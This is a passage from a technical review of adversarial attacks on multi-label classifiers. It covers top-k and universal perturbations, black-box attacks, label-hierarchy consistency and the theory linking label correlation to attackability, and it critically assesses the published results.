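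Attacks on the top $k$ work with ranks instead. Multiclass attacks usually aim to change only the highest-ranked label, as *TkML-AP* (2021) by Hu and colleagues points out. To push every true label out of the top $k$, an attacker needs at least $k$ false labels that outscore the best true one:

$$\max_{c \in Y} f_c(x+r) \;<\; \text{the } k\text{-th highest } f_j(x+r) \text{ among } j \notin Y,$$

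where $Y$ is the set of true labels. The attacker can lower the true labels, raise false ones or do both. With 80 labels and $k = 3$, there are 82,160 possible top-three sets. A subtler variant, *When Measures are Unreliable* (2023), hides one label and moves other true labels up the ranking, so that the usual metrics barely fall.

### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, but an attacker can instead prepare a universal perturbation in advance. A multiclass attacker needs only one for each target class. A multi-label attacker who wants to choose any target set would need one for every subset of the labels, and 100 labels have about $10^{30}$ subsets. Even with only 25 labels and target sets of exactly five, there are 53,130 sets, and computing each perturbation requires repeated passes over the training images.

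*Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) avoids this by learning one vector $u_i$ per label and adding up the ones the attacker needs:

$$u_\Omega = \sum_{i \in \Omega} u_i .$$

Training each vector separately and then adding them fails. Mahmood and Elhamifar mapped the combinations of two such vectors and found hardly any region where both labels flipped, so they trained the vectors to work in combination. For each label $k$, the algorithm adds a random mix of the other vectors to $u_k$ and adjusts $u_k$ so that label $k$ still flips. A second term penalises changes to any label whose vector is not in the mix. The vectors must also be orthogonal to one another. Training time then grows in proportion to the number of labels instead of doubling with each new one.

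They tested this on 100 OpenImages labels, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 against a model trained with the ASL loss. The table shows the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded for each target set size.

| Universal perturbation | 1 label | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for that exact target set | 97.6 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
| Trained separately, then added | 97.6 | 29.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
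| Trained with random mixes, then added | 97.3 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.2 |

With 20 targets, the compositional attack also changed 1.67% of the other labels, slightly more than the 1.47% for perturbations trained on the exact set. A version that searched for the worst mix instead of drawing one at random did much worse, succeeding on only 32.3% of images.

These perturbations are large, however. The budget is five times the 0.01 that Mahmood and Elhamifar used in their 2024 attack, which respects relations between labels. The perturbed images had an average structural similarity to the originals of about 0.67, where 1 means identical. With a budget of 0.01, the success rate on single NUS-WIDE labels fell from 97.6% to 38.5%.

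The attacks also transferred unevenly between models. On NUS-WIDE, perturbations learned on the ASL model fooled ML-Decoder on 89.9% of images when they targeted one label and 75.4% when they targeted five. Perturbations learned on ML-Decoder fooled ASL on 33.5% and 0% of images, respectively. Mahmood and Elhamifar conclude that the two models often share vulnerable regions, but the evidence is much stronger for single labels than for larger sets.

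### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker who cannot see gradients can search by trial and error or build a substitute model. *Evolutionary Multilabel Adversarial Examples* searches for image perturbations using differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates, creates new ones from the differences between existing ones and retains those that work better. *Multilabel black box adversarial attacks only with predicted labels* proposes two attacks that need even less access, using only the predicted labels and not their probabilities. The multiclass methods in *A comprehensive transplanting of black box adversarial attacks* performed well on most attack goals but not on the largest one, reversing every label.

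For tabular data, an anonymous manuscript, *Multi-Label Black-box Attacks via Evolutionary Structured Many-objective Adversarial Perturbations*, takes the second approach. The attacker trains a small substitute classifier and one perturbation that is applied to a compressed version of each row. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data, then turns the result back into a full row. The attack needs the training data but never queries the real model.

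The manuscript tests three classifiers on nine datasets and reports attack success rates of 81.3% to 100% on the large ones. It counts any drop in a row's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) as a success. On CAL500, which has 174 labels, the rate was 33.3% for two of the classifiers.

The most extreme results are for genbase and yeast, where the F1 of two classifiers fell to zero. Their Hamming losses were 4.7% and 30.1%, almost the same as the share of labels present in those datasets (4.6% and 30.3%), so both classifiers had probably stopped predicting any labels. The autoencoder may also have caused some of the damage, because the original rows were compared with rows that were both perturbed and reconstructed.

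*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes a text attack in which the attacker sees only the labels that the victim model returns. The attacker first submits 50 texts. A language model turns each text and its returned labels into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into three groups, which might correspond roughly to positive, neutral and negative emotion. The attacker then trains a substitute classifier to predict a text's group, which reduces the multi-label problem to a multiclass one.

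To alter a text, the attacker picks the group furthest from it in meaning. The attacker then deletes each word in turn to find the ones whose removal most raises the substitute model's probability for that group, and replaces those words with synonyms, one at a time, until the substitute's prediction changes or the text differs too much from the original.

Wang, Liang and colleagues tested this on three public emotion classifiers with texts from two datasets. They measured the average share of a text's original labels that the attack removed. With one query per text, beyond the initial 50, the share ranged from 29.3% to 52.9%. The competing label-only attacks removed 10% to 28% and typically used around ten queries or more. With five candidate texts, the new attack removed 43.3% to 76.3%. The measure ignores false labels that the attack adds, so a text that keeps "joy" and gains "anger" counts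 as a complete failure.

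## How do relations between labels constrain an attacker?

An attack on one label can fail by flipping unrelated labels or by leaving in place related labels that should have flipped too. Mahmood and Elhamifar show both problems in an image with a person and a bicycle, where the classifier also predicts the parent categories "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle". The attack aims to remove "bicycle". With a perturbation budget below 0.2, both parent categories stayed in the output without any specific type of vehicle. With a budget above 0.125, "person" changed too. No budget removed "bicycle" and its parent categories without also changing "person".

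### Two losses in conflict

The plain attack raises the loss on the target set Ω and ignores all other labels. The obvious correction is to subtract a second loss over the remaining labels, $\bar\Omega$, so that errors on them count against the perturbation:

$$\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\ L_{\Omega}(x+r) - L_{\bar\Omega}(x+r).$$

This can fail, for example, when an input has two numbers, the gradient of the target loss is (1, 1), and the gradient of the other labels' loss is (1, 0). The plain attack moves along (1, 1) and raises both losses. The two-loss attack moves along the difference, (0, 1), which raises the target loss and leaves the other unchanged.

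If the list has many more labels, the gradient of the second loss may grow to (3, 0), because that loss is a sum over all of them. The difference becomes (−2, 1), and a step in that direction changes the target loss by 1 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −1, so the attack makes the model more confident in the predictions it should overturn.

Mahmood and Elhamifar found strong conflict of this kind on OpenImages, which has 9,600 labels. They took the dot product of the two gradients, which is −1 when the directions are exactly opposite, and most values were −0.8 or lower. They hypothesize that models learn spurious correlations between labels in training. If "car" and "road" depend on the same features, an attacker who wants to remove one and protect the other needs to change the same pixels in opposite ways.

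Mahmood and Elhamifar define both gradients as gradients of ordinary cross-entropy, so a negative product would mean that raising the target loss lowers the other loss, which would help the attacker. The finding makes sense if they instead compared the two terms of the attack's objective, one of which has a minus sign.

Keeping all the remaining labels fixed is also hard for other methods. When Mahmood and Elhamifar tried this with ML-DeepFool on VOC, it failed to converge on more than 90% of images.

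### Removing the conflict by projection

The two-loss attack asks for more than the attacker needs, because it rewards making the other labels even more secure. Mahmood and Elhamifar require only that the total loss on those labels stay the same. For a small perturbation, this means that $r$ must be orthogonal to the gradient $g$ of that loss. Any direction $v$ can meet the condition once the attacker subtracts the part that lies along $g$:

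$$Pv = v - \frac{g\cdot v}{\|g\|^2}\,g .$$

Projecting (1, 1) against (1, 0) gives (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). Projecting it against (3, 0) also gives (0, 1), because the length of $g$ cancels out. So adding labels can no longer overpower the attack just by making the second gradient larger.

The method projects the signs of the target gradient and rescales the result so that the largest pixel change equals ε. This is a shortcut, because finding the best step under both conditions would require a linear programme. The attack repeats this step inside AutoPGD, a version of PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size.

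On OpenImages, Mahmood and Elhamifar project only when the normalised product of the gradients is −0.85 or lower. Otherwise they scale the two gradients to equal length and combine them as in the two-loss attack. Raising this threshold made the attack succeed more often but also flipped more unrelated labels.

The projection holds only a sum of losses constant, so the loss on "tree" can still rise if the loss on "road" falls by the same amount. The linear-programming attack by Zhou and colleagues is stricter because it constrains each label separately.

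### Changing more labels to stay consistent

Even with a perfect projection, an attack that removes "vehicle" and protects every other label gives an implausible output, because "car" remains. Mahmood and Elhamifar therefore enlarge the target set before the attack starts. They arrange the labels in a hierarchy, taken from WordNet for VOC and NUS-WIDE, and search for the smallest set of labels that must change together, which they call the consistent target set.

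The search for labels to remove runs down the hierarchy from each target and then up. On the way down, it adds every predicted child of a removed label, unless the child has another parent that remains. On the way up, it adds each parent that has no other predicted child. To remove "boat" from a picture with no other vehicle, the attacker must also remove "craft" and "vehicle". If the picture also contains a car, the attacker must still remove "craft" but can leave "vehicle".

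The formal definition of consistency is narrower than this search. It requires that a predicted parent have at least one predicted child and that a parent with no predicted children be absent, which are the same condition. This condition allows "car" without "vehicle", although Mahmood and Elhamifar use that combination as an example of an output that reveals an attack.

They tested the full method against three others with one target label and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01. The table gives the percentage of images on which the attack flipped the target and left a consistent output. The figures in brackets are the percentages of unrelated labels that flipped when the attack succeeded.

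| Dataset and model | Plain | Two losses | Linear programme | Consistent set and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ML-GCN | 75.5 (4.9) | 68.9 (3.0) | 6.7 (0.1) | 99.4 (2.7) |
| VOC, ASL | 52.8 (4.6) | 39.7 (2.3) | 2.4 (0.1) | 98.8 (2.2) |
| VOC, ML-Decoder | 66.2 (5.3) | 50.6 (2.7) | 3.7 (0.1) | 96.2 (2.7) |
| NUS-WIDE, ML-GCN | 43.5 (1.5) | 27.4 (0.4) | 3.5 (0.1) | 95.8 (0.5) |
| NUS-WIDE, ASL | 50.0 (2.0) | 35.5 (0.7) | 4.8 (0.0) | 96.1 (0.8) |
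| NUS-WIDE, ML-Decoder | 56.4 (4.1) | 30.4 (1.0) | 4.1 (0.0) | 84.9 (1.1) |

Flipping the target label was usually easy. The plain attack flipped it on 100% of VOC images with ML-GCN, but the output was inconsistent on about a quarter of them. The two-loss attack did worse because it held parent labels in place, whereas the plain attack sometimes removed them by accident, as when an attack on "boat" also turned off "craft".

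The effect is stronger for the linear programme. It flipped the target label on 56.1% of VOC images with ML-GCN and changed almost no other labels, but only 6.7% of images were both successfully attacked and left with consistent labels.

The gap between the plain attack and the new one widened with more targets. For two targets on NUS-WIDE with ML-GCN, the plain attack succeeded consistently on 31.7% of images and the new one on 91.3%.

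### Which part of the method matters

The method combines a larger target set with a projection. Its 2022 forerunner, *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, used the larger target set without the projection and protected the remaining labels with the ordinary second loss. With one target and a budget of only 0.004, it achieved consistent success against ML-GCN on 100% of VOC images and 99.6% of NUS-WIDE images. The larger target set probably eased the conflict because it included the labels most closely tied to the target, so the attack no longer had to protect them.

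The 2022 experiments also show why an attacker has to consider the whole hierarchy. Without the second loss, attacks using the enlarged target set produced VOC outputs that were consistent around the target on 95.6% of images but consistent everywhere on only 55.0%, because the perturbation had broken relations in other parts of the hierarchy.

The second loss stops working on OpenImages. Mahmood and Elhamifar compared three ways to treat the other labels, using the enlarged target set, the ASL model and a budget of 0.05 for all three. They drew 100 random target sets of each size. The table again gives the percentage of consistent success, with the percentage of unrelated flips in brackets.

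| Treatment of other labels | 1 target | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 99.7 (0.53) | 77.9 (0.65) | 87.6 (0.77) | 80.1 (0.78) | 82.1 (0.88) |
| Add a second loss | 90.9 (0.30) | 46.6 (0.21) | 19.5 (0.05) | 13.1 (0.03) | 8.8 (0.02) |
| Project | 99.6 (0.32) | 93.8 (0.16) | 87.6 (0.21) | 80.1 (0.11) | 82.0 (0.06) |

Projection made the output more consistent than ignoring the other labels only when there were two targets. It mainly reduced unintended flips. With 9,600 labels, even a small percentage can mean many flips. With five targets, 0.88% is about 84 labels and 0.06% is about six. With one target, even the projected attack flipped about 31 unrelated labels per image.

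Protecting other labels also makes universal perturbations less successful on their targets. In *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, Mahmood and Elhamifar doubled the weight on protecting non-target labels in NUS-WIDE. Unintended flips fell from 8.32% to 6.58%, but success on single targets fell from 98.5% to 85.5%. The paper reports no consistency rates for these perturbations.

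### Choosing easier targets or giving up on hard ones

An attacker who has some choice of goal can use correlations between labels to avoid conflicts. Ma and colleagues use a matrix of cosine distances to measure how closely labels are related. In a targeted attack, they replace the attacked label with the one most correlated with it. In an untargeted attack, they start with the label for which the model's confidence is lowest.

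Ma and colleagues report high success with small perturbations, but a later comparison by Su and colleagues is less encouraging. For untargeted attacks on the top three labels in VOC 2012, Ma and colleagues' correlation method succeeded on 95.97% of images, against 95.53% for the earlier top-$k$ attack by Hu and colleagues. On MS-COCO it did slightly worse, with 99.40% against 99.83%. Its perturbations were 8% to 10% larger on the two datasets, although the method was designed to keep them small. Su and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own attack, so a test by a third party would be stronger evidence.

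van Thiel measured the links between labels inside the classifier itself. The procedure attacks one label at a time on 100 images and records the average change in the model's confidence in every other label. Doing this separately for adding and removing labels gives two matrices, because a link may work in only one direction. These matrices help van Thiel's subset attack choose its targets.

Su and colleagues deal with conflicts by letting the attack give up on some labels. In their example, the attacker wants to remove all three labels from a picture of a person, a motorbike and a boat. With equal weights, the attack lowered the labels' probabilities to 0.62, 0.55 and 0.38, so only "boat" fell below the threshold of 0.5. When they cut the weight on "person" to a tenth, the probabilities were 0.87, 0.39 and 0.37. The attack then removed both "motorbike" and "boat", though "person" had a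 higher probability than with equal weights.

Their algorithm sets these weights automatically. Let $\zeta_j$ be the amount by which the attack currently misses its requirement on label $j$, and let $\kappa$ be a tolerance. The weight is

$$w_j = \min\!\big(1,\ \kappa/\zeta_j\big).$$

A requirement that the attack misses by less than $\kappa$ keeps its full weight, and one that it misses by ten times $\kappa$ gets a tenth of that weight. The algorithm raises $\kappa$ by 1% whenever the overall objective improves, which gradually restores weight to harder requirements, and lowers $\kappa$ if the objective gets worse. Su and colleagues also prove that with equal weights, the search can jump between separate regions that each satisfy only some of the requirements.

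The gains are modest. In the hardest test, which was to fill the top three places with the labels the model considered least likely, success on VOC 2012 rose from 56.8% with the attack by Hu and colleagues to 60.6%, with the same average perturbation. On MS-COCO it rose from 82.6% to 83.1%. Su and colleagues estimate that about 40% of VOC 2012 images have no ideal attack in this test, but they base the estimate on the failures of an existing attack, which can fail even when a solution exists.

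Giving up on labels that are hard to change can also conflict with semantic consistency. If "vehicle" is harder to remove than "car", an attack that removes only "car" will leave the image labelled as a vehicle but not as any particular kind of vehicle. Su and colleagues did not measure consistency.

### How much depends on the hierarchy

The plain attack's low scores on VOC depend on the 15 parent categories that Mahmood and Elhamifar added. None of the dataset's original labels is a parent of another, so without these additions no output could break their rule.

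The VOC hierarchy built from WordNet also has some odd relations. "Bus" belongs to "public transport" and not to "vehicle", so an attacker can remove "vehicle" and leave "bus" without breaking any rule. "Person" is beside "vertebrate" instead of under it. The rule that a parent needs a predicted child is also valid only if the labels include every child of that parent. A model that correctly recognises a tractor as a vehicle would break the rule, because "tractor" is not one of the labels.

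On OpenImages, the official hierarchy covers only 600 of the 9,600 labels. The consistency score therefore excludes about 94% of the labels, which helps explain how an attack can flip dozens of unrelated labels and still count as consistent.

Results also depend on the experimental set-up. On VOC, the plain attack's consistent success against ML-GCN was 28.1% in the 2022 paper and 75.5% in the 2024 one, while against ASL it was 54.4% and 52.8%. The later experiments used a larger budget and a stronger optimiser, but Mahmood and Elhamifar do not explain why only ML-GCN's result changed so much. Success also varies with the choice of target. For sets of three targets on NUS-WIDE, the plain attack's average against ML-GCN was 31.2%, with a standard deviation of 24.8 points.

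Neither paper tests a deployed system that checks for consistency. Both assume a defender who uses the same hierarchy as the attacker, and a defender with different rules might catch outputs that are consistent under that hierarchy. Consistency could still help an attacker when nobody checks for it. If a car brakes for anything labelled "vehicle", an attacker who removes only "bicycle" will not stop it from braking.

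A checker would also need outputs on unaltered images to be consistent, and Mahmood and Elhamifar do not report how often they are. Evidence from driving video suggests that such consistency can be rare. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added logical rules to a dataset of road scenes. There are 243, according to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023), including one that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once.

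*Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) reports that six leading models of the time broke at least one rule in at least 89% of their predictions, whatever the threshold. A checker that applied the rules to those models would flag most ordinary footage, so an attacker's inconsistent output would be hard to pick out. These rules are more varied than a hierarchy of categories, so the rate may not carry over to VOC or NUS-WIDE.

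## Does learning label correlation make a classifier easier to attack?

A classifier gains accuracy by learning label correlations, since a road in the picture makes a car more likely. Yang, Han and Zhang argued in two papers from 2021 that this also makes it easier to attack, because a perturbation that flips one label tends to flip related ones too. Their geometric argument holds for an attacker who wants to flip as many labels as possible, provided nothing else about the classifier changes. But trained models also differ in how far inputs lie from the thresholds and how steeply the scores change with the input, and these differences can matter more than correlation.

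In the earlier paper, published in the AAAI proceedings in May 2021, Yang and colleagues showed how to estimate attackability. The argument about correlation comes from the later paper, *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification*.

### Why related labels flip together

Suppose a classifier is linear and gets two labels right, each by a margin of 1. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the directions in which the two scores become more correct, both of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. To flip both labels, a perturbation $r$ has to satisfy

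$$u_1 \cdot r \le -1, \qquad u_2 \cdot r \le -1 .$$

The shortest solution points along $-(u_1+u_2)$ and has $\ell_2$ length $1/\cos(\theta/2)$. Flipping one label alone requires a length of 1. The last column below gives the increase in squared length when the attacker also flips the second label.

| Angle between $u_1$ and $u_2$ | Length to flip both | Extra squared length for the second label |
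|---|---|---|
| 0° (aligned) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 1.15 | 0.33 |
| 90° (orthogonal) | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 2.00 | 3.00 |

With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can flip both labels when their directions are 60° apart, but only one when they are 90° apart. The gap widens with more labels. A perturbation of length 1 can flip 20 aligned labels, but flipping 20 orthogonal ones takes a length of about 4.47.

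However, alignment does not make the first label easier to flip. It also hinders an attacker who wants to flip only one of two aligned labels. Mahmood and Elhamifar tried to remove this gradient conflict.

### Estimating how many labels can flip

Attackability, the expected largest number of flips within the budget, can be written as a search over sets of labels:

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{T:\ \|r_T\| \le \varepsilon} |T|\Big],$$

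where $r_T$ is the smallest perturbation that flips every label in $T$ and no others. With 20 labels there are over a million sets $T$ for each input, and checking even one of them means solving a targeted attack. Yang and colleagues classify the problem as a mixed-integer non-linear programme, for which exact methods such as branch-and-bound take exponential time in the worst case.

Their approximation, Greedy Attack Space Expansion (GASE), builds up one set $S$ a label at a time. At the current perturbed input, it computes for every remaining label

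$$d_j = \frac{|h_j(x+r)|}{\|\nabla h_j(x+r)\|},$$

where $h_j$ is the label's score relative to its threshold. This is roughly the distance to the point where the label flips. GASE picks at random among the labels with the smallest distances, adds the chosen label to $S$ and runs a targeted attack on the whole set. It stops when the perturbation exceeds the budget. The average size of $S$ over all inputs is the estimate.

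A simpler greedy search would run a separate attack for every candidate label at every step. By the paper's formula, it needs 164 attacks to flip 10 of 20 labels, while GASE needs nine.

Yang and colleagues also give a guarantee. They state that a randomised greedy search reaches at least a quarter of the highest possible value of

$$\psi(S) = |S| - \|r_S\|^2 .$$

This guarantee is weaker than it looks because it applies to the number of labels minus a squared length, not the number of labels alone. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies the squared length by 65,025 and can change which set is best.

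The proof also assumes that flipping one more label never gets easier as $S$ grows. The table above shows that this fails for related labels. At 60°, flipping the second label takes 1 if it is flipped first, but only 0.33 more once the first label has flipped. The assumption holds at 90° and above, where labels are independent or conflict. So the guarantee does not cover correlated labels, although Yang and colleagues say that the greedy step benefits from correlation.

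GASE still worked well in practice. Yang and colleagues tested it with linear support vector machines on stalking apps and proteins, and with Inception v3 on VOC 2012 photographs and satellite images. It flipped about as many labels as the slower greedy search, and sometimes more. Both methods beat three alternatives, including one that ranked labels by how hard each one was to flip with the rest held fixed, which ignores any transfer between labels.

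### What the risk bound contains

The later paper turns the geometry into a bound on adversarial risk, the expected loss when an attacker makes the worst change within the budget. The theorem covers a linear classifier with one weight vector $w_j$ per label and the hinge loss, $\ell = \sum_j \max(0,\,1-y_jh_j(x))$, where $y_j$ is +1 for a present label and −1 for an absent one. With $n$ training examples, the bound is

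$$R(\varepsilon) \le R_{\text{emp}}(\varepsilon) + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{CMI}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_W\big(\ell(W,z)+C_{W,z}\,\varepsilon\big)^2\Big]} .$$

$R_{\text{emp}}(\varepsilon)$ is the adversarial loss on the training data. It exceeds the ordinary training loss by at most $\varepsilon$ times an average of $C_{W,z}$, where $z$ is an input with its true labels and the average is taken for the worst weights that training could produce. The supremum in the formula also runs over all the weights that training could produce.

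When one example from each of $n$ pairs is picked at random for training, the conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much the trained weights reveal about those picks. It is high for a model that memorises its training data. Yang, Han and Zhang show that the CMI is at most the joint entropy of the weight vectors plus the entropy of the data. The joint entropy is lower when the weights for "car" largely determine those for "road". This is their explanation of why learning correlation improves accuracy on unaltered inputs.

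The factor $C$ measures how far one perturbation can affect many labels:

$$C_{W,z} = \max_{b_1,\dots,b_m \in \{0,1\}} \Big\| \sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j\,y_j\,w_j \Big\|_2 .$$

The $b_j$ select the labels that the attack affects. For two labels with unit weight vectors, $C$ is 2 if the signed vectors $y_jw_j$ are aligned and about 1.41 if they are orthogonal. Flipping both labels took a perturbation of length 1 in the aligned case and 1.41 in the orthogonal case, so a higher $C$ goes with a smaller perturbation for the joint attack.

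The signs matter because correlated labels do not always occur together. Suppose "car" and "road" have the same unit weight vector. When both are present or both are absent, $C$ is 2. When only one is present, the signed vectors point in opposite directions and $C$ falls to 1. If the labels agree on a share $p$ of inputs, the average $C$ is $1+p$, which exceeds its value for orthogonal weight vectors once $p$ is above 0.41, as it easily is for strongly correlated labels.

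### Why a higher bound need not mean a higher risk

A higher upper bound does not prove that the risk is higher. It is also unclear whether correlation raises or lowers the bound, because it lowers the CMI but raises the $C$ that multiplies it inside the square root. The reasoning about CMI also relies on another upper bound. In the proof, the entropy of the data covers all $2n$ examples, so it grows with $n$ and cancels the division by $n$.

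$C$ also depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight in a linear classifier doubles $C$ but changes no prediction and no distance to a threshold, so attackability stays the same. A training penalty on $C$ could therefore lower it just by shrinking the weights, without separating the labels.

Yang, Han and Zhang state that the conclusion also holds for neural networks, but they prove it only for the linear case. In a network, the last layer's weight vectors can be orthogonal while the gradients with respect to the pixels are closely aligned, because all labels share the earlier layers.

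The direct geometric argument avoids some of these problems, but it holds the margins fixed. If learning correlation also moves inputs further from the thresholds, the attacker needs a larger perturbation. At 60°, raising both margins from 1 to 1.3 increases the perturbation length needed to flip both labels from 1.15 to 1.50, which is more than the 1.41 needed for orthogonal labels with the original margins.

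### A training penalty on transfer

The soft attackability estimator (SAE) takes account of both margins and gradients. Moving an input a distance $c$ in a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the score of label $j$ to about $h_j + c\,v\cdot\nabla h_j$. The label flips when this reaches zero, and the shorter the distance, the more attackable the label is. SAE adds up $1/c$ for all labels that the movement endangers and then takes the worst direction. Under an $\ell_2$ norm, the result is

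$$\phi(x) = \max_{b_1,\dots,b_m \in \{0,1\}} \Big\|\sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j\,\frac{\nabla h_j(x)}{h_j(x)}\Big\|_2 .$$

For the two labels with margins of 1, this again gives 2 or 1.41. If one of the margins is 2, the values fall to 1.5 and 1.12. Unlike GASE, SAE needs no budget and runs no attack. A greedy algorithm selects the labels by repeatedly adding the one that increases the norm most, until the norm stops rising.

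To train a more robust classifier, Yang, Han and Zhang add $\lambda$ times a modified SAE to the loss. This version divides each label's gradient by $\max(e^{y_jh_j}, 0.01)$ instead of by the label's score. A correctly predicted label whose score is 2 from the threshold therefore gets a weight of 0.14, a label at the threshold gets 1, and a wrongly predicted label whose score is 2 from the threshold gets 7.4.

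They tested the method on the stalking apps, VOC 2012 and the satellite images. They compared it with an $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights, a nuclear-norm penalty that favours low-rank weight matrices, a separate penalty on each label's gradient, and a direct penalty on $C$ in the last layer. The table gives the F1 score under attack, computed over all label decisions pooled together (micro-F1). Without an attack or a penalty, the scores were 0.76, 0.83 and 0.82 respectively.

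| Data and $\ell_2$ budget | No penalty | $\ell_2$ | Nuclear norm | Each label separately | $C$ | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking apps, 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Stalking apps, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| VOC 2012, 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| VOC 2012, 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Satellite images, 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
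| Satellite images, 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

SAE did best in every row, but none of the methods made the classifiers safe. On VOC 2012, even the larger budget allows a root mean square change of only about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, with pixel values from −1 to 1 and Inception v3's usual input size of 299 pixels square.

The most informative comparison is between the separate and joint penalties. Penalising each label's gradient separately gave 42% to 60% of SAE's improvement. Transfer isn't needed to explain that part, since smaller gradients make every label harder to flip. The remaining improvement of 0.03 to 0.09 in F1 is consistent with joint effects, but the paper gives no error bars or repeated runs.

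SAE also made the classifier less accurate on unaltered data, though the paper reports this drop only for the stalking apps. As $\lambda$ increased, micro-F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.53 under attack but fell from 0.76 to 0.70 on unaltered data. Macro-F1, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, rose by only 0.09 under attack and fell by 0.20 on unaltered data, from 0.66 to 0.46.

In the same test, the average alignment of the weight vectors fell from 0.23 to 0.12, or from about 0.18 to 0.06 excluding each label's perfect alignment with itself. Because the penalty also reduces gradients, the test does not isolate the effect of lower alignment from that of flatter scores.

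The main comparison includes neither adversarial training nor a gradient-free attack. The lack of a gradient-free attack matters for the image models, because a penalty on gradients can make a gradient-based attack fail without moving the decision thresholds much further away.

### Low rank favours aligned labels

The earlier paper recommends low-rank weights, which seems to conflict with the later argument. The earlier paper's risk bound for linear classifiers has a term that grows with $\sqrt{R/n}$, where $R$ is the rank of the weight matrix. If two labels have identical weight vectors, their weight matrix has rank 1, but they are also the easiest labels to flip together.

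The nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, illustrates the conflict. For two unit weight vectors, it is 1.41 if they are aligned and 2 if they are orthogonal. These values are reversed for $C$, so penalising the nuclear norm favours alignment, while penalising $C$ discourages it. The bounds are compatible because the rank affects the gap in performance between training data and new data, which shrinks as $n$ grows, and $C$ affects how much loss the attack adds.

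In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the nuclear-norm penalty lowered attackability more than adversarial training did. On VOC 2012, a moderate penalty of 0.01 reduced the average number of flipped labels from 10.8 to 8.5 in the later paper. In the earlier paper, the same penalty on the same type of model lowered micro-F1 on unaltered images only slightly, from 0.827 to 0.819.

A penalty of 0.1 reduced the number of flips to 4.9, but macro-F1 on unaltered images fell from 0.736 to 0.143. Some of that robustness probably comes from the model no longer responding to many labels, since predictions that don't depend on the image can't be flipped by altering it.

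The test of SAE as a measure used these same models. SAE and GASE ranked them in the same order on all three datasets. But there were only five penalty strengths per dataset, and a stronger penalty lowered both scores every time. The test does not show whether SAE can rank models with different architectures.

### Later evidence from transformers and graph networks

Attacks on newer models spread between related labels. van Thiel tested Query2Label, which uses a transformer's attention mechanism to detect each label in an image. Under attack, the model's confidence in labels that often occur together in MS-COCO tended to rise or fall together. The same pattern appeared with images from a dataset the model had not been trained on, so it comes from the model and not just the test images.

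An attack can also strengthen the correlations in a model's output. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021) examined CheXNet, a classifier for chest X-rays, and found stronger correlations between its labels after a PGD attack. The label "Infiltration" appeared 38,000 times before the attack and 210,000 times after. This is a side effect of the attack and doesn't show that the correlations learned in training made the attack easier.

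Testing that requires comparing models that have learned label correlation to different degrees. Van Thiel's results allow a rough comparison, and they go against the theory. On MS-COCO, Query2Label showed much stronger correlations than a convolutional network trained with the ASL loss, but it was much harder to attack. The table gives the average number of labels, out of 80, that the same baseline attack flipped.

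| $\ell_\infty$ budget | ASL | Query2Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 41.7 | 9.2 |
| 0.012 | 70.5 | 16.5 |
| About 0.024 | 79.3 | 29.1 |

Query2Label, the model with stronger correlations, was also more accurate, with an mAP of 84.1% against 80.1%. It therefore did better on both accuracy and robustness, whereas the theory predicts a trade-off between them. But the models differ in much more than correlation, and van Thiel used a perturbation five times as large to measure Query2Label's correlations (0.005 against 0.001), which may have exaggerated how much the correlations differ.

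The theory has some support within Query2Label. At a budget of 0.024, van Thiel's subset attack flipped 33.7 labels when it used both correlation and confidence, compared with 30.9 when it used confidence alone. At the two smaller budgets in the table, correlation made almost no difference. For ASL on MS-COCO, the attack did best when it ignored correlation completely.

The model's initial confidence was a better predictor of which labels would flip. Among absent labels on MS-COCO, its correlation with the attack's success was 0.76 for ASL and 0.72 for Query2Label. An absent label with higher confidence is closer to its threshold, which suggests that margins help explain which labels flip.

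Graph networks give the theory mixed support. ML-GCN, which passes information between related labels, was easier than ML-LIW to force into showing every label, and *A comprehensive transplanting of black box adversarial attacks* found it easier to make ML-GCN hide all its labels. But in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the weakest attack, the one-step fast gradient sign method, worked better against ML-LIW. On the two larger datasets, it made ML-LIW show at least two labels on at least 81% of images, compared with no more than 4.4% for ML-GCN.

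ML-LIW is also a poor control because part of its training loss is meant to capture relations between labels. Both models learn label correlation, but in different ways, and they also differ in architecture and accuracy.

A fairer test would change only the links between labels. Zhu and colleagues describe graph methods that fix these links in advance, learn them once for all images, or compute them separately for each image. A researcher could train the same network twice, once with its correlation matrix and once with an identity matrix, which stops the labels from exchanging information, and then compare the margins and the number of labels that flip. None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of correlation.

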